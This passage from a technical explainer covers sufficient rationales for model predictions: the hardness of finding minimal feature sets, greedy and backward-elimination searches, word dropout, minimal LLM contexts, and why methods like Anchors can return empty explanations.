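- **Baseline sufficiency (fixed replacements):** deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k words exists is NP-complete. One run of the model is enough to check a proposed set, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.
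- **Probabilistic sufficiency (sampled replacements):** the problem is NP^PP-hard, which is probably harder still, because even checking one set means adding up the probabilities of all the replacements that preserve the label.
- **Robust sufficiency (any replacement within a range):** the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, also probably harder than NP-complete, because checking one set means ruling out every replacement that would change the label.

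Even approximating the smallest sufficient set is hard in the worst case. For fixed or sampled replacements, Bassan and colleagues state that guaranteeing a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for every ε above zero. With n = 1,000 words and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 500. For replacements within a range, the factor is n^(1/2−ε), or about 16 here.

The published proof for fixed replacements has a gap, although the result is correct. The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, the largest group of points that all connect to one another, and makes the smallest sufficient set equal to the points outside that clique. But a good approximation of the outside points can be a very poor approximation of the clique. If the largest clique has 50 of 100 points, the full input is only twice as long as the smallest sufficient set, yet it corresponds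 to a clique with no points.

A different construction shows that even a very rough approximation of the smallest sufficient rationale is NP-hard to find. It starts with a logical formula with m variables, treats each variable as an input feature, and adds many dummy features. The network gives the label if the formula is true or if every feature is present. Some set of at most m features is therefore sufficient if an assignment makes the formula true, and otherwise only the full input is. With enough dummy features, even a very rough approximation would distinguish these two cases and so determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

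*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) goes further and rules out any bounded approximation factor for explaining a single prediction, even when all the replacements come from one stored example. "Bounded" presumably means that the factor doesn't grow with the input, since a full input of length n is at most n times as long as the smallest sufficient rationale, unless that rationale is empty.

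These theorems all concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles, so they don't show how well a simple search does on film reviews. Practical searches can also be slow. In Bassan and colleagues' tests, the search for anchors exceeded a ten-minute limit on 20% of IMDB reviews.

### Adding one word at a time

Vafa and colleagues use an approximate search that they call greedy rationalization. It starts with no words, or with the last word of the context in the case of GPT-2, and repeats three steps:

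1. Check whether the label is the model's most probable prediction given the selected words. If it is, stop.
2. Otherwise, try adding each remaining word in turn and record the label's probability.
3. Keep the word that gave the highest probability, and return to the first step.

In their "bark" illustration, the search has already selected "dogs". Adding "The" gives "bark" a probability of 0.04, "and" gives 0.03, "hungry" gives 0.13 and "loud" gives 0.41, so the search adds "loud". It then stops only if no other word in the vocabulary is more probable than "bark". If "loud" and "dogs" gave "howl" a probability of 0.45, the search would have to continue.

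The search needs only the model's output probabilities, and it takes little compute when the rationale is short. Selecting m words from a context of t words takes roughly mt runs of the model, each on at most m words. The compute for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the input length, so the total is of order m³t. Selecting ten words out of 1,000 takes nearly 10,000 runs, which together compare about 380,000 pairs of words, while a single run on the full context compares a million. For 20 words, the total rises to about 2.8 million pairs.

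Vafa and colleagues timed the search on GPT-2 Large. It took 0.30 seconds per rationale on average, or 1.22 seconds when the model received the full context with the unselected words masked. Exhaustive search took more than 60 seconds, even though they ran it only where the smallest rationale had at most six tokens (words or pieces of words).

Vafa and colleagues motivate the method by analogy with set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Greedy selection has a proven guarantee for set cover, which relies on the added sets never uncovering an item. The guarantee doesn't carry over to rationales, because adding a word to a sufficient rationale can make it insufficient.

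### When an added word undoes a rationale

In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) give the simplest example, in which "great" is positive and "not great" is negative. They also counted such reversals in SST-2, a collection of phrases and sentences from film reviews. Of its 66,973 texts, 21% appear inside a longer text with the opposite label. Nesting is unusually common in SST-2 because it includes many fragments of its own sentences, but even among nested pairs the labels differ 24% of the time. People assigned these labels, and a classifier that fits them well must reverse its predictions in the same places.

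A test is monotone if adding words can never turn a pass into a fail. Sufficiency isn't monotone, as the invented review "Not dull. Great!" shows.

| Words kept | Probability of positive | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | no |
| "not" | 0.25 | no |
| "dull" | 0.05 | no |
| "great" | 0.90 | yes |
| "not", "dull" | 0.45 | no |
| "not", "great" | 0.10 | no |
| "dull", "great" | 0.48 | no |
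| all three | 0.95 | yes |

"Great" is sufficient, but "great" and "not" together are insufficient, and adding "dull" makes the set sufficient again. This makes it difficult to tell whether a rationale is as small as possible. Removing any one word from the full review changes the prediction, so every word looks necessary. *DD-CAM* (2026), which explains image classifiers, calls a set with this property 1-minimal. But "great" is sufficient by itself, so a 1-minimal set can be three times as long as necessary.

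Greedy rationalization finds "great" at its first step. It does worse on "Decent, not bad", where "not" and "bad" indicate positive sentiment only together. Suppose "decent" alone gives positive a probability of 0.45, and "not" and "bad" each give less. The search selects "decent", which is insufficient. Adding "not" would lower the probability to 0.40, and adding "bad" instead would lower it to 0.35, but the search must add a word, so it adds "not". Adding "bad" next raises the probability to 0.92. The rationale is all three words, although "not bad" alone gives 0.90.

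Neutral words make this worse. If the review also has seven words that leave the probability at 0.45, the search adds all seven before "not" and returns ten words when two would be enough. Greedy rationalization has no second pass to delete unnecessary words. Such a pass would fix this example, and for a ten-word rationale it would take at most 55 more runs of the model.

Even with the smallest sufficient set, the prediction may change when more features are added. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, show a sea turtle photograph where the selected patches preserve the correct prediction, but adding three more changes it to "coral reef". They measure this with a stability rate, which is the share of all ways of adding up to r features, including adding none, that leave the prediction unchanged. For "great" in the table, the rate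 at r = 1 is one third, because adding either other word flips the label. About 150 random samples are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, whatever the model. Reporting the rate next to a short rationale would let readers see whether adding more of the text could easily change the prediction.

### Removing words instead

Backward elimination starts from the full text and repeatedly removes the word whose loss leaves the label's probability highest. On "Decent, not bad", it removes "decent" first and ends with "not bad". Carter and colleagues prefer backward elimination because the model always receives the remaining words together, so the search can detect that "not" and "bad" depend on each other.

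On "Not dull. Great!", the result depends on when the search stops. If it stops as soon as removing any single word would break sufficiency, it returns the full review. Carter and colleagues avoid this by removing words until none are left, then taking the smallest sufficient set the search passed through. The search first removes "not", which leaves "dull" and "great" at 0.48, and then "dull", which leaves "great" at 0.90. If "dull" and "great" together had scored 0.40 instead, the search would have removed "great" first and never found that it is sufficient alone.

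They prove that their result is always 1-minimal and that no smaller set along the search path is sufficient, but a smaller sufficient set may exist elsewhere. Bassan, Huang and Katz confirm that backward elimination can fail to find a subset-minimal set, which is a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset. For neural networks, even this weaker goal is NP-hard when the replacements come from a dataset. They also prove that the difficulty disappears if one averages over all inputs, because fixing more features never lowers the average chance of preserving the prediction. But that average requires fixing the same positions in every input, which makes sense for the columns of a table but not for text, since the ninth words of two reviews are unrelated.

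Backward elimination also takes a lot of computation on long texts. Removing 1,000 words one at a time requires about 500,000 runs of the model, most of them on hundreds of words. By the same count of word pairs, this is about 650,000 times the computation needed to build a ten-word rationale from nothing. Running the candidates for each step in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

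Delta debugging, a software-testing technique for shrinking an input that crashes a program, speeds up removal by testing whole blocks. The algorithm splits the input into two halves and, if either half still causes the crash, continues with that half. Otherwise it divides the input into smaller blocks, tests each block alone, and then tests what is left after removing each block. It stops when it can't remove any single element without losing the crash. When the algorithm is used to find rationales, it checks whether the model still gives the same prediction.

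*SkillReducer* (2026) uses delta debugging to shorten the descriptions an AI agent uses to choose among its skills. It removes clauses while the agent still chooses correctly. The paper describes the result as having no smaller subset that works, but this assumes a monotone test, in which adding clauses to a working description never breaks it. If one clause can cancel another, as "not" cancels "great", the algorithm guarantees only that no single clause can be removed.

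### Teaching a model to read fragments

Every search of this kind runs the model on fragments, which is a problem if the model was trained only on complete texts. Vafa and colleagues show this with an artificial language. Each sequence has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then whichever digit was more common. A model that receives three 1s and none of the other digits should give 1 a probability of about 0.79, since 0 could still be more common once the other 14 are counted. A transformer trained on complete sequences was too confident when it received only a few digits. A second transformer, trained with random digits missing, came much closer to the correct probabilities, and the two performed equally well on complete sequences.

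This training method is called word dropout. In principle, a model trained to predict the next word from every possible subset of the context learns the correct probabilities for each subset. But if every subset of GPT-2's 1,024-token context were equally likely to be chosen, 99% of them would have between 464 and 560 tokens, and the model would practically never train on anything as short as a rationale. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave GPT-2 Large the full context half the time. The other half, they chose a length at random and then a random subset of that length. The fine-tuning took 15 hours on one GPU and did not make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

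On a set of sentence templates, fine-tuning shortened the average greedy rationale from 13.1 tokens to 7.1. The best competing method, which ranks words by their average attention weight, improved from 19.5 to 14.5. Much of a rationale's apparent length can therefore come from the model's trouble with fragments. However, the shorter rationales explain the fine-tuned model. Using them to explain the original GPT-2's predictions requires assuming that fine-tuning didn't change the basis for those predictions, and equally good predictions on full texts don't establish that.

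A model trained with words hidden in one way may not handle words hidden in another. When random words replaced the mask tokens used in training, the share of predictions that Bassan and colleagues' networks preserved fell from 98% to 76% on IMDB and from 96% to 45% on SNLI. Bassan and colleagues also object that random dropout gives no guidance on which words to hide or how many, and so may hide words the model needs to learn the task. Vafa and colleagues' results show no such damage for GPT-2 or their translation model.

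### How greedy rationalization performed in 2021

Vafa and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and is tiny by current standards, and on a small German–English translation model. They compared the method with alternatives that rank words by gradients or attention weights.

The templates tested whether a rationale contains the word that matters and leaves out irrelevant ones. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, an aside mentions a dream about a grandmother, and the model has to name the capital. In all 175 examples, GPT-2 gave the same answer with and without the aside. Exhaustive search found the true minimum for 40 of the examples, those whose smallest rationale had six tokens or fewer. On these 40, greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the minimum, compared with 2.6 times for the best baseline. That is impressive given the hardness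 theorems, but it is weak evidence about predictions that need many words.

Nearly every rationale from every method included the key word, such as "Japan". The methods differed more in how often they avoided the irrelevant aside. Greedy rationalization selected nothing from it in 43% of cases, compared with 13% for the best baseline. More than half of the greedy rationales still included a word that the prediction did not need.

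To compare rationales with those of people, Vafa and colleagues used 107 passages from Lambada, a collection in which readers need the wider context to guess the last word. One volunteer ranked 15 words by how much they would help. Another saw them one at a time and guessed the last word at each step. The words revealed before the first correct guess became the human rationale, which averaged six words.

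| Lambada passages | Greedy rationalization | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 17.9 | 48.7 |
| Overlap with human rationale (F1) | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Every method had to satisfy the same hard constraint. Vafa and colleagues added words in each baseline's order until the model predicted the target, as they did for the greedy search. Comparing the rationale lengths therefore tests only how well each method orders words. It is not evidence that a hard constraint gives better rationales than a soft one, since no method used a soft constraint. The greedy search also had a built-in advantage because it chooses each word by its effect on the target's probability, which is closely related to the stopping test, while the baselines never measure that effect.

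Overlap with human rationales also depends partly on length. After five tokens, the baseline that averages all attention weights agreed better with the human rationales than greedy rationalization did. Its complete rationales agreed less well than the greedy ones because they needed dozens more words to reach sufficiency. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation when they compared rationales with human alignments between German and English words. The first source word chosen was correct 66% of the time for averaged attention and 64% for greedy rationalization, but the complete greedy rationales matched the alignments better. Someone who only wants the few most relevant words may do as well with attention weights, which take a single run of the model.

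The other translation test joined unrelated sentence pairs end to end, so any word selected from the wrong sentence was a mistake. Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 such words from the German side, against 0.40 for the best baseline. But 9% of greedy rationales contained at least one, compared with 6% for a gradient method. Greedy rationalization made fewer mistakes overall because it rarely selected several wrong words at once.

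### Minimal contexts for large language models

Recent work on larger models often makes the search manageable by considering far fewer subsets. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider only the words immediately before the prediction. They take texts for which LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2-7B correctly predicts the next token, then give the model only the last 32 tokens. They lengthen that window by 16 tokens at a time (64 for long documents) until the model again ranks the correct token first, with a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up. A 1,000-token text takes at most about 60 tests.

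The last 96 tokens were enough for 75% to 80% of predictions in texts of up to 7,000 tokens, even in government reports and book chapters. This result covers only predictions that the models got right with confidence, which probably favours easy ones. The window is also a poor substitute for a rationale. The shortest window tested was 32 tokens, although two of those might be sufficient, and a prediction that depends on one distant name needs a window that includes all the text after it. Because sufficiency isn't monotone, a slightly longer window could also reverse the prediction.

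Vakilian and colleagues also required the model's whole output distribution to stay close to the one from the full text, and this stricter test increased the amount of context needed. Under their tighter limit, many predictions needed either a short window or nearly the full text, mostly when the texts were shorter.

In *Knowing When to Stop* (2025), the model instead reads a document from the beginning in chunks, and a small classifier attached to some of its attention heads estimates whether the model has read enough to answer a question. Stopping early saves computation, but the classifier can be wrong, so the method does not enforce sufficiency. If the answer is near the end of the document, the model still has to read almost all of it.

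Other researchers allow gaps in the selected text. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) applies backward elimination to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. At each step, the method deletes the token whose removal least reduces an objective such as the answer's likelihood, then rescores the remaining tokens. The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee the best subset.

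*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies delta debugging to few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples for the model to imitate. The model's task was to translate students' prompts into logical expressions. The researchers wrote out the correct expressions for two inquiries of two prompts each, then cut the worked examples down as long as the model's answers stayed correct. A set that is minimal for two inquiries may well fail on a third, so the result is more useful as an explanation of those answers than as a generally sufficient prompt.

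*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measures how many context tokens a model must keep to predict text about as well as it does with all of them. As the context grew, the required number rose, but its share of the context fell. Each attention operation selects its own tokens, up to a common limit. A token that one operation drops may still affect the prediction through another, so the limit is not the length of a rationale. Part of the increase may reflect useful information in the added text, because longer contexts also improved the full model's predictions.

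## When the smallest sufficient rationale is empty

Greedy rationalization checks for sufficiency before it adds a word. If the label y is already the model's default prediction, the search stops and returns ∅. An exhaustive search would also return ∅, because it meets the constraint and no set is smaller. A hard constraint therefore excludes an empty rationale only when it is insufficient.

| | y is the default prediction | y is not the default prediction |
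|---|---|---|
| Soft constraint | ∅ is sufficient, and it is optimal if λ is at least the highest gain per word | ∅ is insufficient, but it is still optimal if λ is at least the highest gain per word |
| Hard constraint | ∅ is sufficient and is always the answer | ∅ is insufficient and is never the answer |

A hard constraint can produce more empty rationales than a soft one. Suppose again that the model predicts negative by default, with a probability of 0.60, and that a negative and a positive review each need a pair of words to reach 0.95 for their own label. At λ = 0.1, the penalised objective selects words in both reviews, while the hard constraint selects words only in the positive one.

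The same happens to every other review that the model labels negative. If the method deletes unselected words, every review shrinks to the same empty input and gets the same default prediction. A classifier that labels half of all reviews negative then gets empty rationales for half of them, even if its default probability of negative is only 0.51. At exactly 0.50, the two labels are equally probable, so ∅ counts as sufficient for both and every rationale is empty.

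### Empty anchors

Users of Anchors get this outcome in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the greatest coverage (the share of perturbed inputs that satisfy it) among those with a precision of at least 0.95. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a way to speed up the search, states the same goal. The empty rule has no conditions, so every perturbed input satisfies it and its coverage is 1, the maximum possible. It is therefore the answer whenever its precision is at least 0.95.

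Seldon, the company behind the Alibi software library, says in *Anchors* that an empty anchor indicates "no salient subset of features that is necessary for the prediction to hold". That is slightly too strong. At a threshold of 0.95, one perturbed input in twenty can still get a different label, so some combination of features may well matter. Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls empty anchors "expected behaviour" and adds that they can be typical of very imbalanced datasets.

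Imbalance can produce empty anchors for tabular data, where Alibi draws the free features from the training set. Under the empty rule all features are free, so its precision is the share of sampled rows that get the same label as x. If the model gives nearly every row one label, the empty rule meets the precision threshold for every input with that label. Seldon warns that inputs from the minority class can instead have very long anchors, because the sampled features are mostly typical of the majority. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their tabular models on balanced versions of the datasets, which makes empty anchors less likely.

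For text, however, an anchor can be empty even when the default prediction is the other label. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) shows that the original software replaces each word outside the anchor with the token "UNK" with probability 1/2, so about half of those words survive in each sample. Suppose a model predicts positive whenever "good" is present, and a review contains "good" five times. The software replaces all five in only one sample in 32, so the empty rule has a precision of 0.969 and passes. It passes because the evidence is redundant, even though the model predicts negative for a review with no words.

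Lopardo and colleagues show a milder version of this effect. Their model predicts positive if "very" and "good" are both present. The anchor includes "very" when the word occurs four times but usually omits it when the word occurs five times, because random replacement almost never removes every copy. The choice of replacement also affects the anchor. In Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, a negative film review needs a longer anchor when similar words replace the missing ones than when "UNK" does.

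### What happens if an anchor must contain a word

Lopardo and colleagues also analyse which anchor an exhaustive search would select. Their search keeps every anchor that is precise enough, narrows these to the shortest, then picks the most precise of those, breaking any tie at random. For linear classifiers, they show that this approximately favours the words with the largest positive weights, adjusted for how rare each word is. But they define an anchor as a non-empty set, so their theory doesn't cover the case where no words are needed.

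That exclusion creates a gap in one of their proofs. They claim that an anchor never includes a word the classifier ignores, because deleting such a word would leave a shorter anchor that is just as precise. But if the ignored word is the whole anchor, deleting it leaves the empty set, which their definition doesn't allow. A classifier that labels every text positive is a counterexample. It ignores every word, yet each single word is an anchor with a precision of 1, and the procedure picks one at random.

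Something similar seems to happen with real classifiers. Lopardo and colleagues compared each anchor for a logistic regression model with an equal number of top-weighted words, measuring overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. Overlap averaged 0.35 on Yelp reviews, but 0.80 on those the model labelled positive with a probability below 0.75. They explain that when the model is confident, many anchors pass and the software picks among them at random. If the empty rule would also have passed, an empty answer would be more accurate than an arbitrary word, but they don't report how often this was the case.

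### A fraud detector

Suppose a hypothetical fraud detector labels 97% of perturbed inputs "not fraud", and the precision threshold is 0.95. For any transaction it labels "not fraud", the empty rule has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 1, so the anchor is empty. A rule such as "the amount is under $500" might have a precision of 0.99, but it isn't chosen because it applies to fewer transactions. For a transaction that the detector flags, the empty rule has a precision of only 0.03, so the anchor must include features that raise the share of "fraud" labels from 3% to at least 95%.

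This asymmetry suits many uses. A bank has to justify blocking a payment, but hardly anyone asks why a grocery purchase went through. However, every approved transaction gets the same empty anchor, including the surprising ones. Suppose a customer sends $4,000 at 3 a.m. from a new phone to an account they have paid for years. With the amount, hour and phone fixed, the detector labels 60% of perturbed inputs as fraud. With the recipient fixed too, it labels only 2% as fraud. The familiar recipient evidently made the difference, but the anchor is empty, just as it is for the grocery purchase.

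The precision of 0.97 is an average over all kinds of perturbed transactions, most of which look nothing like this one. Because precision isn't monotone, the empty rule can pass while a rule that fixes three suspicious features fails badly. We also can't tell from an empty anchor whether the detector works, since a detector that never flags anything would get empty anchors too, though with a precision of 1.

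### Starting from the last token

Vafa and colleagues start their search with the last token of the context because a transformer predicts the next token from its representation of the last one. Their equivalent of an empty rationale is therefore a rationale that contains only the last token.

A rationale containing only the last token may or may not be strong evidence for the prediction. If the context ends in "Supreme" and the model predicts "Court", the last token is excellent evidence. If the context ends in "of" and the model predicts "the", the last token may add little evidence beyond the fact that "the" is common. One way to tell these cases apart is to swap in other last tokens and check whether the prediction changes.

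The same rule applied to the volunteers who ranked words in the Lambada passages. They had to start with the word just before the missing one. The overlap between greedy and human rationales therefore includes a word that both the search and the volunteers had to include.

### Labels defined by the absence of evidence

For some labels, people mark nothing either. In the Wikipedia comments that Carton and colleagues studied, annotators highlighted personal attacks, so a harmless comment normally has no highlighted words. Human rationales cover about 35% of the text in comments with attacks and less than 5% in the others. The pattern is weaker in E-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators marked close to 40% of the words when the first sentence supports the second and 16% when it does neither. Carton and colleagues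 describe both cases as evidence through absence.

In both datasets, the model's default prediction is the label for which there is little evidence to mark. It predicts "no attack" from an empty comment. On E-SNLI, it learned a strong bias towards "neutral" even though the three classes are balanced, so imbalance in the data isn't the only source of a default.

An empty rationale always gets a comprehensiveness score of 0 on Carton and colleagues' scale, because removing it leaves the text, and therefore the model's prediction, unchanged. This penalty is fair if the annotator overlooked something, but not if the comment contains no attack. For labels that mean something is absent, it is better to check whether the unmarked text contains evidence for the other label.

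Carton, Mei and Resnick (*Extractive Adversarial Networks*, 2018) deliberately build this kind of emptiness into a model meant to highlight attacks where there are any and little or nothing elsewhere. They start from the selector and predictor of Lei and colleagues. With its usual random starting values, the predictor gives an empty input a score of about 0.5, halfway between "harmless" and "attack". They change the bias term in the predictor's last layer from about 0 to −2.94, so that an empty input scores 0.05.

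Under the penalties in their objective, the default affects whether the selector highlights anything in a harmless comment. Suppose a comment has a target score of 0. With a default of 0.5, the squared error of an empty rationale is 0.25. Each selected word adds 0.0006 and each switch between selected and unselected words adds 0.0012, so the selector could highlight a phrase of up to 412 words to show that the comment is harmless before the penalties outweighed that error. With a default of 0.05, the squared error is 0.0025. Highlighting a single word in the middle of the comment adds 0.0030, which is more than it could save. When the target is 1, the same change in default raises the error of an empty rationale from 0.25 to about 0.90, so finding the attack can reduce the loss by more.

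They tested the change against highlights by 40 students on about 1,100 comments, split between tuning and testing. The share of the model's selected words that the students also marked rose from 38% to 48%, while the share of the students' marked words that the model selected fell slightly, from 52% to 49%. Accuracy in detecting attacks stayed at 95%. In theory, the model should learn a suitable bias term, but the starting value affected the results even after long training.

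Carton, Mei and Resnick then added a second predictor that looks for attacks in the text outside the rationale. This allowed an empty rationale to signal the label, because if only comments with attacks have words cut out, the presence of gaps reveals the label. They prevented this by swapping the gaps between harmless and attacking comments in half of the training examples. With both changes, the rationales had an F1 of 0.53 against the students' majority vote, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.55 for the average student.

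This approach requires a label that makes sense as a default. Carton, Mei and Resnick point out that beer reviews have no such label, because no rating is the natural choice for a review without evidence. For such tasks, they suggest starting from the mean and spread of the ratings in the training data and selecting the words that narrow the range of plausible ratings.

### Whether an empty rationale explains anything

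The case for accepting an empty rationale is that it is accurate. The model didn't need any particular word to give this label, and a method that must select one may select it at random. A person would also mark nothing in a harmless comment.

But a model can use features that it doesn't need to reach its label. In the negative review, a pair of words supported the label, but the empty rationale omits them, even though a reader may want to know what influenced the model. If those words were an actor's name, the empty rationale would hide a flaw that the same method might expose in a positive review. The $4,000 transfer is a worse case, because the omitted feature prevented the opposite label.

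A stricter threshold helps when the default only slightly favours the label. If the label needs a probability of at least 0.70, ∅ fails in the negative review at 0.60 and the pair passes at 0.95. With the fraud detector, the threshold would have to be above 0.97 to exclude ∅. At 0.98, a rule only needs to cut the share of "fraud" answers from 3% to 2%. Since Anchors selects for coverage, it may choose a common feature that makes "fraud" only slightly less likely, such as the age of the customer's account, over the familiar recipient.

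One could instead set the threshold relative to the default, using the rescaled sufficiency score of Carton and colleagues, which an empty rationale always fails. In the negative review, a required score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.775. This works less well when the full input barely changes the default probability. If the probability is 0.970 by default and 0.974 on the full input, the same required score means the rationale must raise the probability by only 0.002. If the full input lowers the label's probability, the score is undefined because its denominator is zero.

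Robust sufficiency is much stricter if the free features can take any value. ∅ is then sufficient only if the prediction is the same across the whole domain. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024), which uses this standard, includes a classifier that outputs "yes" if either of two features equals 1. When both equal 1, either feature alone is a minimal explanation. ∅ is not one, because the output is "no" when both features are 0. In the fraud example, a single possible transaction that the detector flags is enough to rule out ∅.

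However, the result depends heavily on the domain, and at either extreme the rationale is of little use to a moderator. If only tiny changes are allowed, ∅ is sufficient for any text far enough from the decision boundary. If any word can replace any other, an insult could replace any word left free in a harmless comment, so the rationale may have to be the entire comment.

Asking a contrastive question is more promising. Carton, Mei and Resnick suggest that explaining why an item has a label means explaining why it doesn't have some alternative. With only two labels, the question also needs a starting point other than ∅, because ∅ already favours y over the alternative. For the transfer, one could fix the amount, the hour and the phone, which together make "fraud" more likely, and look for the smallest addition that restores "not fraud", which is the recipient. For the groceries, there may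 be no set of features that points to fraud, in which case an empty answer is right. However, someone has to choose the starting point, and a different choice could give a different answer.

The remedy that takes the least computation is to report the default prediction next to the rationale, which requires one extra run of the model. "Negative, with no words needed" is more informative if the reader also learns that the probability is 0.60 without the text and 0.95 with it. The gap shows that some words mattered, but not which ones. Carton and colleagues call this gap the null difference, but they set it to zero whenever the full input makes the label less probable. Giving both probabilities is better for an explanation. If "not fraud" has a probability of 0.97 by default and 0.70 for the transfer, the null difference is zero, but the two probabilities show that something in the transfer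 raised the predicted probability of fraud.
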